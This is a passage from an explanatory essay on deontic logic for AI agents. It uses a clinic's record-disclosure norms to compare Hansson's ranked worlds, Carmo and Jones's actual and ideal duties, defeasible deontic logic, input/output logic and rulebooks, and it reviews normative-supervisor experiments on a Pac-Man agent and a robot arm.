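Bengt Hansson's dyadic deontic logic of 1969, which followed work by Sven Danielsson, ranks worlds instead of dividing them into two classes. O(B/A) is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A holds. Here is one ranking for the clinic.

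| Rank | d | n | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | The record stays private and the agent sends nothing |
| 2 | false | true | The agent sends a false alarm |
| 3 | true | true | The record leaks and the agent tells the patient |
| 4 | true | false | The record leaks and the agent says nothing |

Norm 1, which has no condition, becomes O(¬d/⊤). The best world, at rank 1, contains no disclosure, so norm 1 holds. O(n/d) depends only on the worlds with a disclosure, at ranks 3 and 4. The better one contains a notice, so norm 2 holds. O(¬n/¬d) depends only on the worlds without a disclosure, at ranks 1 and 2. The better one contains no notice, so norm 3 holds. All three norms and d are true at rank 4, where the agent has leaked a record and told nobody, so the list is consistent.

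The norms are also independent. Moving the reported leak to the top makes only norm 1 false, swapping ranks 3 and 4 makes only norm 2 false, and swapping ranks 1 and 2 makes only norm 3 false.

Conditional obligations can represent duties that arise after a violation because a duty may no longer hold when its condition is strengthened. In the table, O(¬n/⊤) is true, since the best world contains no notice, but O(¬n/d) is false. The drawback is that O(n/d) alone doesn't imply O(n/d ∧ t), where t means that today is Tuesday. That inference also needs a ranking in which Tuesdays make no difference.

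Someone also has to supply the ranking, but the engineer can often compute it from the list of norms. Suppose the norms are ¬d, d → n and ¬d → ¬n, and world A is better than world B if B breaches every norm that A breaches and at least one more. The quiet day breaches nothing. A reported leak breaches norm 1, an unreported leak breaches norms 1 and 2, and a false alarm breaches norm 3. This ranking gives the right answer for all three norms, and nobody has to justify numbers to a patient.

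The computed ranking does not compare a false alarm with a reported leak, since each breaches a norm that the other respects. The software must therefore use the right definition of "best". Xavier Parent's survey of these logics, in Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2021), distinguishes optimal worlds, which are at least as good as every other candidate, from maximal worlds, which no candidate beats. Suppose a notice has gone out and a program computes what is obligatory given n. Neither of the two worlds with a notice is optimal, so if "best" means optimal, there are no best worlds. Every statement is then vacuously true in all the best worlds, which makes everything obligatory, including deleting the backups. If "best" means maximal, both worlds count as best and these absurd obligations do not follow.

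Lennart Åqvist gave axioms for such logics. His weakest system, E, works with any ranking. In E, duties under the same condition can be combined, whatever follows from them is also obligatory, and equivalent conditions give the same duties. E also includes O(A/A), and the principle that if C is obligatory given A and B together, then "if B, then C" is obligatory given A. System F adds that a condition that could be true never makes both B and not-B obligatory. This can fail in E because a condition may have no best worlds, for instance when the candidates get better without end. System G adds that if B is permitted given A, and "if B, then C" is obligatory given A, then C is obligatory given A and B. When "best" means maximal, this principle requires a ranking without gaps, so the clinic could not rely on G with its computed ranking.

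Most philosophers think ordering semantics, which ranks possible worlds, solves Chisholm's puzzle. In *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, Won uses a new "CTD Trilemma" to argue that this approach still has difficulty representing duties that arise after a violation.

### From conditional duties to plain ones

O(n/d) means that sending the notice is obligatory given a disclosure. To act, the agent needs to know whether it must send the notice now. It can derive an unconditional duty from a conditional one in two ways.

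- Factual detachment: from O(B/A) and A, infer OB.
- Deontic detachment: from O(B/A) and OA, infer OB.

Factual detachment derives On from norm 2 and the leak, and deontic detachment derives O¬n from norms 3 and 1. Using both without restriction brings back the contradiction in the first row of the SDL table. Loewer and Belzer observe in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that philosophers have responded to the puzzle with two quite different conditional operators, each of which captures only part of what "ought" means.

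Åqvist's systems support deontic detachment but must reject factual detachment because they contain O(A/A). With factual detachment, a disclosure d and O(d/d) would yield Od, so whatever the agent did would be its duty. These logics therefore describe the ideal correctly, but they never derive an unconditional duty to notify after a disclosure.

Factual detachment can also yield a duty to respond to a violation that the agent can still prevent. Suppose the email sits in an outbox for ten minutes, during which the agent can recall it but will not. It is then true that the agent discloses the record, so factual detachment yields a duty to notify the patient, although the agent's duty is still to recall the email. Judith Decew objected on these grounds that a condition must be settled, not merely true, before one may detach a duty from it. Her objection no longer applies once the email has left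 the server, because the disclosure is then settled.

This suggests a simple procedure for the clinic. The agent collects all the relevant facts it can no longer change, calls them S, and asks which acts are obligatory given S. During the ten minutes, S does not include d, so the agent ought to keep the record private and send no notice. Afterwards, S includes d, so the agent ought to notify. The agent never needs a general rule of factual detachment, but it does need a reliable way to tell what it can still change.

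Pigozzi and van der Torre describe another proposal, which changes deontic detachment instead. From norms 1 and 3, one may infer the combined obligation O(¬d ∧ ¬n) but not O¬n by itself, so the agent can also have On without a direct conflict. But this requires giving up inheritance, which would derive O¬n from the combined obligation, and a check of the rule book before release needs inheritance to find conflicts.

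### Carmo and Jones on actual and ideal duties

José Carmo and Andrew Jones build the idea of a settled fact into the logic. They keep a conditional obligation operator O(B/A) and add two notions of necessity. Something is actually necessary if it is fixed given what the agents have decided to do, among other things. It is potentially necessary if it would be fixed whatever they had decided. Each notion has its own unconditional obligation operator, written Oa for actual duties and Oi for ideal ones.

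The logic restricts factual detachment. From O(B/A), one may infer OaB if A is actually necessary and both B and not-B are still actually possible. The rule for OiB is the same, except that "potentially" replaces "actually".

Suppose the agent in the outbox example has decided not to recall the email. Disclosure is then actually necessary, but the agent can still choose whether to notify the patient, so norm 2 yields Oa n. Non-disclosure remains potentially possible because the agent could have decided otherwise. Norm 1 yields Oi¬d, and norm 3 yields Oi(¬d → ¬n), which together give Oi(¬d ∧ ¬n). The agent ideally ought to keep the record private and send nothing, but actually ought to notify the patient. Because the operators differ, these obligations don't contradict each other or create a duty to send a false alarm.

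Carmo and Jones set nine requirements for a solution. These include consistency, independence, and giving norms 2 and 3 the same logical form, which the first row of the SDL table doesn't do. The solution must also work when neither time nor action separates the duties. In an example from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, there ought to be no dog, there ought to be a warning sign if there is a dog, and there ought to be no sign if there isn't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carmo and Jones's solution meets all nine requirements.

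The encyclopedia also objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings, and treats both duties as ordinary ones that apply at different times. This matters more to a linguist than to an engineer, who can label duties however she likes. Its other objection is more serious for software. If the actual duties are meant to guide conduct, then by deciding not to recall the email, the agent replaces its duty to recall it with a duty to apologize for it. An agent could therefore escape any duty by resolving to break it. The clinic can avoid this by counting disclosure as settled only when the email has physically left, whatever the agent plans.

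### Errors in the published systems

Gabbay and Schlechta (2010) found in *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* that the system's axioms don't prove everything that its models make true, so a prover built on them could miss duties. They also noticed that a plain duty disappears when the agent cannot violate it, and asked whether this means that no laws apply to jail inmates. Likewise, an agent that cannot leak anything because it has no network connection would have no actual duty of confidentiality. This does no harm if the duty returns when the connection does. Gabbay and Schlechta's repair uses a single notion of accessibility and a ranking of worlds, which brings the system much closer to Hansson's.

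The rules for what is obligatory in a context have a worse problem. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen 2020) shows that three of these rules together imply almost any duty after a leak if disclosure is banned. Under the first, what a context requires depends only on what is true within that context. The second turns a duty in a narrow context into the duty "if the narrow context holds, do it" in a wider one. The third preserves a duty in any narrower context where the agent can still fulfil it. The following argument uses these rules to derive a duty to delete the backups.

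1. The agent must not disclose a record.
2. It must not disclose one given "no disclosure or no deletion" (by the third rule).
3. In general, it must make "no disclosure or deletion" true (by the second rule, after simplifying).
4. Given a disclosure, it must still make "no disclosure or deletion" true (by the third rule, because it can delete the backups).
5. Given a disclosure, it must delete the backups (by the first rule).

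Kjos-Hanssen had given an earlier version in a 1996 term paper that Jones advised at the University of Oslo. Carmo and Jones responded by weakening their rule for combining duties, but the argument above doesn't use that rule.

They published a revised system in 2022. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) derives a milder absurdity from it. The paper's example is about exam grades, but the same argument applies to notifying a patient. Suppose that if the agent notifies the patient today or tomorrow, it ought to do so today, and if it notifies the patient next week or next month, it ought to do so next week. Then "today or next week" is obligatory in both contexts, and therefore also when all four dates are open. If today becomes impossible, "today or next week" is still possible, so it remains obligatory. The agent must therefore wait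 until next week, although it could notify the patient tomorrow.

Both arguments fail at the same step when worlds are ranked. A duty carries over to a narrower context only if at least one of the best worlds is still available there. Once the agent can no longer act today, none of the best worlds is available, so it should act tomorrow, as it does in the best of the remaining worlds.

Kjos-Hanssen also shows that the strongest version of the 1997 system has only three kinds of finite model. In one there are no duties, in another the only duties are to do what is bound to happen, and in the third there is exactly one forbidden world. The clinic has two worlds with a disclosure, so norm 1 could never be true there. He checked these results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The results don't refute the distinction between actual and ideal duties, but an engineer who uses it should take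 the duties in each context from a ranking.

### Cheaper alternatives

The simplest repair is to use SDL with two operators, O₁ for primary duties and O₂ for duties after a violation. Norms 1 and 3 give O₁¬n, norm 2 and the leak give O₂n, and the two don't conflict. This is enough for the clinic's first three norms. It becomes awkward if the agent must also call the compliance officer when it fails to notify the patient, because that duty needs a third operator, O₃, and each further duty of this kind needs another. Defeasible deontic logic represents such sequences with compensation chains. Pigozzi and van der Torre add that whether a duty is primary can depend on the other norms in the list. If the clinic repealed norm 1, norm 2 would become a primary duty, and someone would have to relabel it.

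Jones and Ingmar Pörn proposed a logic of ideality and sub-ideality in 1985. It keeps SDL's acceptable worlds as ideal versions of the actual world and adds sub-ideal versions, in which something has gone wrong. An act ought to happen if it happens in every ideal version and does not happen in some sub-ideal version. This removes the empty duty to disclose or not disclose, because a logical truth never fails. Conditional norms must hold in both kinds of version, and the actual world is always one or the other, so the leak yields a duty to notify. Norms 1 and 3 yield only that it ought to be the case that the agent ought not to notify, which is compatible with that duty. But the false alarm recurs, because the ideal versions still contain a notice without a disclosure.

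A harder test is a norm like the one in James Forrester's gentle murderer puzzle, which says that one must not kill, but if one does, one must kill gently. The clinic might similarly require that if the agent discloses a record, it must disclose it in encrypted form. An encrypted disclosure is a disclosure, so once the agent discloses a record, it has a duty in SDL, by inheritance, to disclose it, which contradicts norm 1.

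| Approach | Does a leak yield a duty to notify? | Does it avoid the false alarm? | Is the encryption norm consistent with norm 1 after a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDL with □ before the conditionals | Yes | No | No |
| SDL with primary and secondary operators | Yes, a secondary one | Yes | Yes |
| Jones and Pörn's ideal and sub-ideal versions | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked worlds | Only as O(n/d) | Yes | Yes |
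| Carmo and Jones's actual and ideal duties | Yes, once the leak is settled | Yes | Yes |

de Boer and Gabbay (2012), in *Two dimensional standard deontic logic*, offer another variation on SDL. They report that it overcomes many of SDL's difficulties with the puzzles of Chisholm, Forrester and Ross and with the Good Samaritan, and remark that someone could have presented it in the 1970s. Reading "if" as a counterfactual ("if the agent were to disclose a record, it would have to notify") also makes the list consistent, but it fails the last two tests in the table for the same reasons as SDL with □.

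Programs that reason with exceptions handle these duties differently. Piazza and Sabatini require derived duties to be consistent with the facts. In their version of Chisholm's puzzle, a manager ought to review a budget, and ought not to submit it for approval if she hasn't reviewed it. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* treats Jones's duty to go as a constraint that applies unless the program can prove that he doesn't go. The solver returns a single acceptable world, in which he stays at home and doesn't tell the neighbours that he is coming.

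This is all an agent needs in order to act, and an ordinary solver can find it, but a monitor needs more. If duties must be consistent with the facts, the duty of confidentiality no longer follows once a record has been disclosed, and the breach may be missing from the monitor's report. Pigozzi and van der Torre call this the drowning problem. Requiring consistency can also make a breach look like an exception. If the agent leaks a record to a stranger, norm 1 still applies and the agent has broken it, but if the patient authorized the disclosure, there is nothing to report. A monitor should therefore check for violations of the original list of norms, separately from whatever the agent uses to choose its next act.

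### Planning for breaches

Laws often impose duties that arise only after someone has failed to comply. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds examples in Articles 20 and 36 of that law. If a high-risk system doesn't meet the Act's requirements, Article 20 obliges its provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If a body that assesses such systems no longer meets the requirements that apply to it, Article 36 obliges the authority that appointed it to restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. Under Article 36, one party's breach creates a duty for another, so an agent may have to act on violations it didn't commit.

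An agent that can represent only ideal conduct has no guidance in these situations. Every available action falls short of the ideal, so the agent either treats them all alike or imitates the ideal as closely as it can, which at the clinic means sending no notice.

An agent with ranked worlds can still follow only the norms that someone has written. Before release, the engineer can check for missing norms by supposing, for each duty on the list, that the agent has irrevocably broken it, and asking what is then obligatory. If the agent has broken norm 1, it must notify the patient. It has irrevocably broken norm 2 if it never told the patient about a leak and no longer can, perhaps because the patient has moved abroad and left no address. The clinic's list requires nothing further in that case, so the compliance officer still has to write a norm for it.

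## Exceptions and priorities between rules

The clinic can treat norm 4, the duty to disclose a record on a lawful request from the health authority, as an exception to norm 1, the ban on disclosure. The engineer has so far done this by rewriting the ban as ¬a → O¬d, where a means "the health authority has lawfully requested the record".

She has to do it this way because SDL is monotonic, so adding premises never removes a conclusion. If O¬d follows from the list on a day without a request, it also follows on a day with one. To prevent this, she must make the ban depend on a further premise, ¬a, so that the list alone never implies O¬d.

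A single exception is easy to write into a norm, but a real clinic has many, and each one adds a condition. With s for "the patient has signed a release", norm 1 becomes (¬a ∧ ¬s) → O¬d. Exceptions can also have exceptions. Suppose a court can seal a record, so that nobody may disclose it even to the health authority. With o for "a court has sealed the record", norm 1 becomes ((¬a ∧ ¬s) ∨ o) → O¬d and norm 4 becomes (a ∧ ¬o) → Od. To add this one norm, the engineer has to find and edit two old ones in a rule book that may contain several hundred.

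The agent also needs more information, because to derive O¬d it now has to establish that there is no request and no release. If nobody has recorded whether the patient signed a release, the agent can't derive the ban, and an agent that may do anything not provably forbidden would be free to send the file. Programmers usually avoid this problem by treating anything unrecorded as false. But then recording a request removes the ban, so the system as a whole is nonmonotonic even though its underlying logic is monotonic.

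### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic, developed by Guido Governatori and others, is explicitly nonmonotonic. A specification in this logic consists of facts, three kinds of rule, and a superiority relation that determines which rule wins when two conflict. The facts and conclusions are literals, meaning atomic statements or their negations, with or without the obligation operator O in front.

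- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. The clinic could use one for the fact that emailing a record to an outsider counts as disclosing it.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) yields its conclusion unless an opposing rule prevents it.
- A defeater (⇝) yields no conclusion of its own and can only block someone else's. Defeaters are useful for permissions.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a proof in this logic as an argument in three phases. To prove OA, the first phase is to find a rule for OA whose conditions hold. The second is to consider every rule for O¬A. The third is to show that each of these opposing rules either doesn't apply or is weaker than a rule for OA that does apply, which need not be the one from the first phase.

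If two opposed rules apply and neither is superior, neither duty follows, and the rest of the rule book works as before. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues prove in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) that a theory with consistent facts never yields both a duty and its opposite if the superiority relation has no cycles. Engineers should check for cycles before release, because one manager may rank norm 4 above norm 1 while another, working on a different chapter of the handbook, does the reverse.

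The logic also has compensation chains. A rule can end in ¬d ⊗ n, which means "do not disclose, and failing that, notify the patient". The first duty holds from the start. The second takes effect only if the first was in force and the facts show that the agent has breached it.

### The clinic's norms, step by step

The clinic's four norms fit into three rules, because a chain can combine norms 1 and 2.

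- r1: ⇒ O: ¬d ⊗ n (the ban on disclosure, with notice as compensation)
- r3: ¬d ⇒ O: ¬n (no notice without a disclosure)
- r4: a ⇒ O: d (disclosure on a lawful request)
- Superiority: r4 > r1

| Facts | What happens between the rules | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| ¬d | r1 and r3 apply and nothing opposes them | O¬d, O¬n |
| d | The agent has breached r1's first duty, so its second takes effect | O¬d, On |
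| a, ¬d | r4 defeats r1, and r3 still applies | Od, O¬n |
| a, d | r4 defeats r1, so r1's second duty never takes effect | Od |

The second row shows the situation in Chisholm's puzzle. O¬d remains derivable after the leak, so a monitor can compare it with the fact d and report a breach. The logic produces no duty to send a false alarm, because it derives only single literals and never combines O¬d and On into O(¬d ∧ n).

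In the last row the agent has disclosed the record lawfully and has no duty to notify anyone, although norm 2 read literally requires notice after any disclosure. The duty doesn't arise because the chain treats notice as a remedy for a breach. If the engineer had written norm 2 as a separate rule, d ⇒ O: n, any disclosure would trigger the duty, so the agent would have to tell the patient about the authority's request and might spoil an investigation. The compliance officer may not have noticed that her sentence allows both readings.

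To handle the court seal, the engineer adds one rule, r5: o ⇒ O: ¬d, and one comparison, r5 > r4. When both a request and a seal are on file, r5 defeats r4 and the ban applies again. If the agent discloses the record anyway, r1's duty to notify also takes effect. For a signed release, the engineer can add the defeater s ⇝ O: d, which blocks the ban without obliging the agent to disclose anything. Neither change requires editing an existing rule, but she still has to state the comparisons, and if many norms have many exceptions, the list of comparisons can be as long as the list of conditions would have been in SDL.

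The drawback of this logic is its small vocabulary. The clinic's rule "letter or phone" has no direct translation, because a disjunction isn't a literal. The engineer can write O¬p ⇒ O: m ("if the agent must not phone, it must mail a letter") and a matching rule for the opposite case, but she has to think of both herself. Inheritance also works only where someone has written a rule for it. However, a logic that handles exceptions can run faster than one that doesn't if it excludes "or". Neufeld and colleagues note that the time to compute all conclusions grows only linearly with the number of rules and literals, whereas checking a flat rule book in SDL is NP-complete.

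A rule doesn't apply when its condition is missing from the facts, and the resulting harm depends on the rule. If the software fails to register the authority's request, the ban still applies and the record arrives late, but if it fails to register the court seal, the agent sends out a sealed record. For an exception like the seal, the engineer may prefer to make r4 depend on a positive fact, such as "the agent has checked the court register and found no seal". That amounts to writing the exception into the rule, but only where an oversight would do serious harm.

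### Where the priorities come from

The logic takes the superiority relation as given. Lawyers often prefer the rule that is later, comes from a higher authority or is more specific. Olson and colleagues prefer the later rule only where two norms overlap, so a later ban on helping to cook in the morning leaves an earlier duty to help on Monday in force for the rest of that day.

Priorities can also rank whole arguments instead of single rules. *A structured argumentation framework for detaching conditional obligations* (2016) gives each conditional norm a number and counts an argument as no stronger than the weakest norm it uses. Suppose the clinic ranks norm 4 at 3, norm 1 at 2, and a rule of thumb, "treat emails from the authority's address as lawful requests", at 1. An argument for disclosure that relies on the rule of thumb has strength 1, so it loses to the ban, which has strength 2.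 Defeasible deontic logic compares only the two rules whose conclusions conflict, so r4 would win however weak the evidence for the request. The weakest-link method seems safer for an agent that strangers can email.

### Default logic and input/output logic

John Horty's theory of reasons builds on Raymond Reiter's default logic. Each norm is a default with a priority, and the agent looks for a stable set of defaults. A stable set contains every default whose condition holds, except those that conflict with the rest of the set or are overridden by a stronger default. After a request, the set contains norm 4 and excludes norm 1. If the two were unranked, there would be two stable sets, and the designer would have to decide whether the agent has both duties or only those on which the two sets agree. Horty's method applies ordinary logic to the conclusions of a stable set, so "letter or phone"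 and "no phone" do yield a duty to write. But a stable set excludes any default that conflicts with the facts, which brings back the drowning problem, in which a duty disappears once the agent has broken it. Reasoning in full default logic is also harder in the worst case than ordinary propositional reasoning.

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced, treats a norm as a pair (condition, requirement) rather than a formula that is true or false. Facts go in and requirements come out. As Farjami (2024) explains in *AI Alignment and Normative Reasoning*, inputs need not reappear among the outputs, so a leak doesn't become a duty to leak. Versions of the logic differ in what else they output, such as weaker requirements or combinations of requirements. After a request, a version that combines outputs leads to deontic explosion. Farjami's operations leave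 out the combining step, which corresponds to dropping aggregation. Constrained versions instead keep only sets of norms whose outputs are consistent, much as Wright's reasoner does. *Defeasible Normative Reasoning* (2024) annotates the proofs in such systems so a reader can see why a norm applied and why the program withdrew a conclusion.

### A weak core with exceptions added on top

One can also keep a weak monotonic logic and handle exceptions outside it. Agata Ciabattoni and Björn Lellmann do this with conditional obligations over weak base logics, including relatives of the Mīmāṃsā logic bMDL. They list the written norms separately. A listed duty extends to any narrower circumstances unless another listed norm has a more specific condition that also holds there and requires something incompatible.

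At the clinic, the list contains O(¬d/⊤), a general ban on disclosing the record, and O(d/a), an obligation to disclose it on request. The condition a is more specific than ⊤, which always holds, so the agent must disclose the record once a request arrives. On a Tuesday without a request, no more specific norm conflicts with the ban, so the agent must keep the record private. Neither conclusion follows in bMDL alone, where even O(¬d/⊤) has no consequences for Tuesdays. Because the specificity rule is applied outside the base logic, that logic stays weak and its proofs stay simple.

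Specificity can't resolve a conflict between two rules when neither rule's condition implies the other's. A court seal and a request from the health authority can each occur without the other, so a rule for each would leave the agent with an unresolved conflict when both occur. The clinic could add a norm for the combined case, O(¬d/a ∧ o), which is more specific than either rule. Van Berkel and Straßer (2025), in *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts*, point out that most formal systems don't model how specificity, duties after a violation, and dilemmas interact, and they offer a calculus that covers all three.

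In *A Bimodal Simulation of Defeasibility in the Normative Domain*, Libal, Pascucci and colleagues (2020) keep the whole logic monotonic. They combine SDL's O with an operator K, "the agent knows that", and write norms as ordinary conditionals about what the agent knows and doesn't know. In this style the clinic's ban becomes ¬Ka ∧ ¬Kd ∧ ¬K¬d → O¬d. The last two conditions mean the agent doesn't yet know whether anyone has disclosed the record.

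Before each query, the software performs three steps:

1. It lists what the agent knows.
2. It adds whatever follows from conceptual truths, such as "goats are animals".
3. It adds "the agent doesn't know" for every remaining statement that the norms mention.

When a request arrives, the software replaces the premise ¬Ka with Ka, and the ban no longer follows. The logic remains monotonic, since no conclusion was lost by adding a premise. The agent doesn't need to prove that there was no request, and the engineer can use existing provers for normal modal logics. Libal and colleagues left a comparison of running times for later work.

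Libal and colleagues' example shows that their method still has drawbacks. Nobody may enclose their land, but owners of animals must build a fence, except that owners of goats must not. The conditions of each rule include its exceptions, so the general ban applies only to people not known to have animals. Someone with goats and herding dogs must not build a fence, but she could surround her land with a wall, because goats are animals and the general ban therefore does not apply to her. In defeasible deontic logic, the goat rule would defeat the fencing rule, leaving no rule to defeat the general ban, so the ban would apply to her. Adding a norm to their list also never removes a conclusion, so a new exception has no effect until someone rewrites the old rule.

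Some rules penalize a violation and others tell the violator how to repair the damage, but a compensation chain doesn't distinguish between them. A goat owner who builds a fence despite a duty not to owes a fine of €100, and the program that encodes this rule derives the fine but no longer derives the duty. Complying with a repair rule may or may not cancel the penalty. A clinic that notifies a patient after a leak has complied with its second duty, but the regulator may still fine it. An engineer who uses ⊗, the operator that forms these chains, should record separately whether fulfilling the second duty cancels the penalty.

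### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tested defeasible deontic logic on an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man by reinforcement learning (trial and error, with points as rewards). Pac-Man collects food in a maze and loses if a ghost catches him. After he eats one of two "power pellets", the ghosts become scared, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The experiment adds the norm that he must not eat ghosts.

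The team added a normative supervisor to the trained agent's control loop without changing the agent itself. At every step, the supervisor translates the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts into facts and passes them with the norms to SPINdle, a theorem prover for the logic. It then removes any move that the conclusions forbid, and the agent picks the best remaining move according to its training. Nothing in the prover links eating a ghost to the move that causes it, so the team added rules such as "if a scared ghost is within range to the north and Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, he must not go north". In SDL, inheritance would extend the prohibition on eating to the moves that entail it, without these handwritten rules.

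The team ran each test for 100 games. They used one policy that had learned to avoid all ghosts and one that had learned to hunt scared ones.

| Policy and norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoider, no supervisor | 88% | 1189.4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hunter, no supervisor | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Avoider, eat no ghosts | 89% | 1193.4 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
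| Hunter, eat no ghosts | 92% | 1211.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hunter, eat no blue ghosts | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hunter, eat no blue ghosts and avoid four danger spots | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The supervisor clearly changed what the hunter did, but the smaller differences are weaker evidence. Zero violations in 100 games is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 100, and the fall from 94 wins to 87 could be chance or the result of avoiding the danger spots.

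The team found those spots by reading the reports the supervisor generates after each violation. In some, every move open to Pac-Man broke a rule. In others, he ate a power pellet and a ghost in the same step. The supervisor judged moves only by the state before them, when the ghost wasn't yet scared, so no rule applied and the agent couldn't recognize that it was breaking the norm.

When every move violates some norm, the supervisor picks a "lesser evil". It scores each move by counting the norms the move complies with and subtracting those it violates. Every norm has equal weight, which is harmless in Pac-Man but would be dangerous at the clinic. An agent with two bad options would leak a record, which violates one norm, rather than miss a reminder and a log entry, which violates two.

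The experiment provides little evidence about exceptions. Neufeld and colleagues note that with a single norm they needed no mechanism for resolving conflicts, so the superiority relation was unused, and SDL with the same hand-written facts could have forbidden the same moves. The experiment supports the architecture, in which a prover filters the actions of a learned policy, but it doesn't show that the prover needs a defeasible logic.

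Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) developed the same supervisor further in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, and say it should handle apparent contradictions between ethical requirements, among other things. Neufeld (2022) used the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, and reports that the method works whatever the size of the punishment. Yet Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni still describe using defeasible deontic logics effectively and efficiently in reinforcement learning agents as an open problem in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) replaced the prover with penalties for violations in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, and their case studies include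 exceptions and duties that arise after a breach.

### A robot arm under a small legal code

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use much more of the logic in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid and must keep it out of the centre cell. If a sign is yellow, the arm must first bring the cube to a check-in cell. The sign then turns green if the cube has stayed out of the centre so far, and red if it hasn't. A green sign permits the cube to enter the centre, and this permission takes priority over the ban. If the cube enters unlawfully, a compensation chain requires the arm to move it out.

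Under a red sign, one rule requires the cube to be in the centre, another forbids it, and neither has priority. A further rule requires the arm to stop moving when the cube is permitted both to be in the centre and to stay out of it. The unresolved conflict triggers this rule and halts the arm, which is roughly the fallback that the clinic's agent needed on a Friday night. Anyone who copies the rule has to word it carefully, because the agent may also do or leave undone any ordinary optional action, so the rule could cause a halt when there is no conflict.

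The arm works from camera images. A learned world model predicts the result of each push, smaller programs called probes read the cube's position from the prediction, and the planner rejects a push if the predicted position is illegal. Waldner and colleagues compared several agents on 400 runs each. The "realistic" agent ignores the law, the "social" agent never chooses a push it predicts to be illegal, and the "deviant" agent treats each violation as a penalty that progress can outweigh.

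The social agent obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. It reached the goal in 66.2% of runs, while the realistic agent almost always reached it. The exception worked as intended. The social agent moved the cube into the centre on 7.4% of its opportunities when entry was forbidden and 53.5% when the sign permitted it. In another test, a rule added midway through each run required the cube to return to its starting cell. When it took effect, the cube was in the centre in 152 of the 400 runs, including 112 where the new rule revoked a green permission to be there. The compensation rule got the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs.

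Perception errors caused most of the failures. An otherwise identical agent with exact knowledge of the cube's position obeyed the law in 93% of runs. The average error in the predicted position was 3.1 cm, but one error in a hundred exceeded 19 cm, which is more than a cell. The social agent acquired a duty to leave the centre 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the cube was somewhere else, so the agent was making amends for a breach it had not committed. Adding a safety margin of 4 cm around the cube raised obedience to 88.7%.

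The remaining problem was turning a verdict into a constraint on movement. "Keep out of the centre" could apply to the cube's midpoint or its whole area, and to its whole path or only the places where it stops. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs of the social agent in four ways. It obeyed the ban in 65.5% of runs on the strictest reading and 97.8% on the most lenient. No choice of logic could settle which reading is right, and a legislator is unlikely to have considered the question. The clinic has the same problem with "disclose", which may or may not cover an unopened email to a nurse at another hospital.

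Deriving a verdict took 16.6 milliseconds on average, and planning each push took 12.5 seconds. The experiment was a simulation with a tiny legal code, but for a rule book of this size, computing time is no reason to avoid defeasible reasoning.

### Ranking rules by how badly each is broken

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) defines a rulebook for self-driving cars as a set of rules ranked by priority, with no obligation operator O. Each rule measures how badly a course of action violates it. Two rules can have equal rank, or no ranking between them. One course of action is better than another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a rule of higher priority.

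Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Konstantin Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli extended this work in *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, published in IEEE Transactions on Robotics in February 2026. The journalist Clarence Oxford contrasts rulebooks with two common designs in *Iowa State Researchers Develop Priority-Ranking Framework To Guide Robot Rule Conflicts* (2026). If a robot uses a single weighted score, a large enough gain in efficiency can outweigh safety. If its constraints are divided into hard and soft, a car that can only brake and perhaps hit a pedestrian or swerve into oncoming traffic has no basis for choosing, because both options break the hard constraint. With a rulebook, the car can choose the less serious violation. Regulators can also fix the top rules and let manufacturers add their own below them. In the reported tests, the team's algorithms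 found plans in cases where standard planners failed.

The engineer computed the ranking of outcomes from the clinic's norms as a simple rulebook without priorities, so the ranking did not determine whether a false alarm was better or worse than a reported leak. Ranking norm 1 above norm 3 makes the false alarm the better outcome and gives the same four-rank table that the engineer first wrote by hand.

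A rulebook, however, handles exceptions differently from defeasible deontic logic. Suppose norm 4 ranks above norm 1 and a request arrives. In defeasible deontic logic, norm 4 cancels the ban for the occasion, so a monitor has no violation to report. In a rulebook, norm 4 only outweighs the ban. Disclosing the record is better than withholding it but still breaches norm 1, and norm 2, taken literally, then makes it better to notify the patient than to stay silent. The monitor would record a justified violation every time the clinic obeyed the law. "Justified violation" is a fair description of a car mounting the kerb to avoid a child, but not of a routine legal disclosure. The engineer can correct this by writing the exception into the measure for norm 1, as she did in SDL.

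Strict priority is also hard to combine with risk. If the top rule is to minimize the probability of leaking a record, an agent will accept any delay to reduce that probability by one in a billion, and the lower rules will matter only in exact ties. The clinic could treat all risks below some level as zero, but someone would have to choose the level, and D'Alessandro's objection that such thresholds are arbitrary also applies here.

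## Obligations of an agent to act

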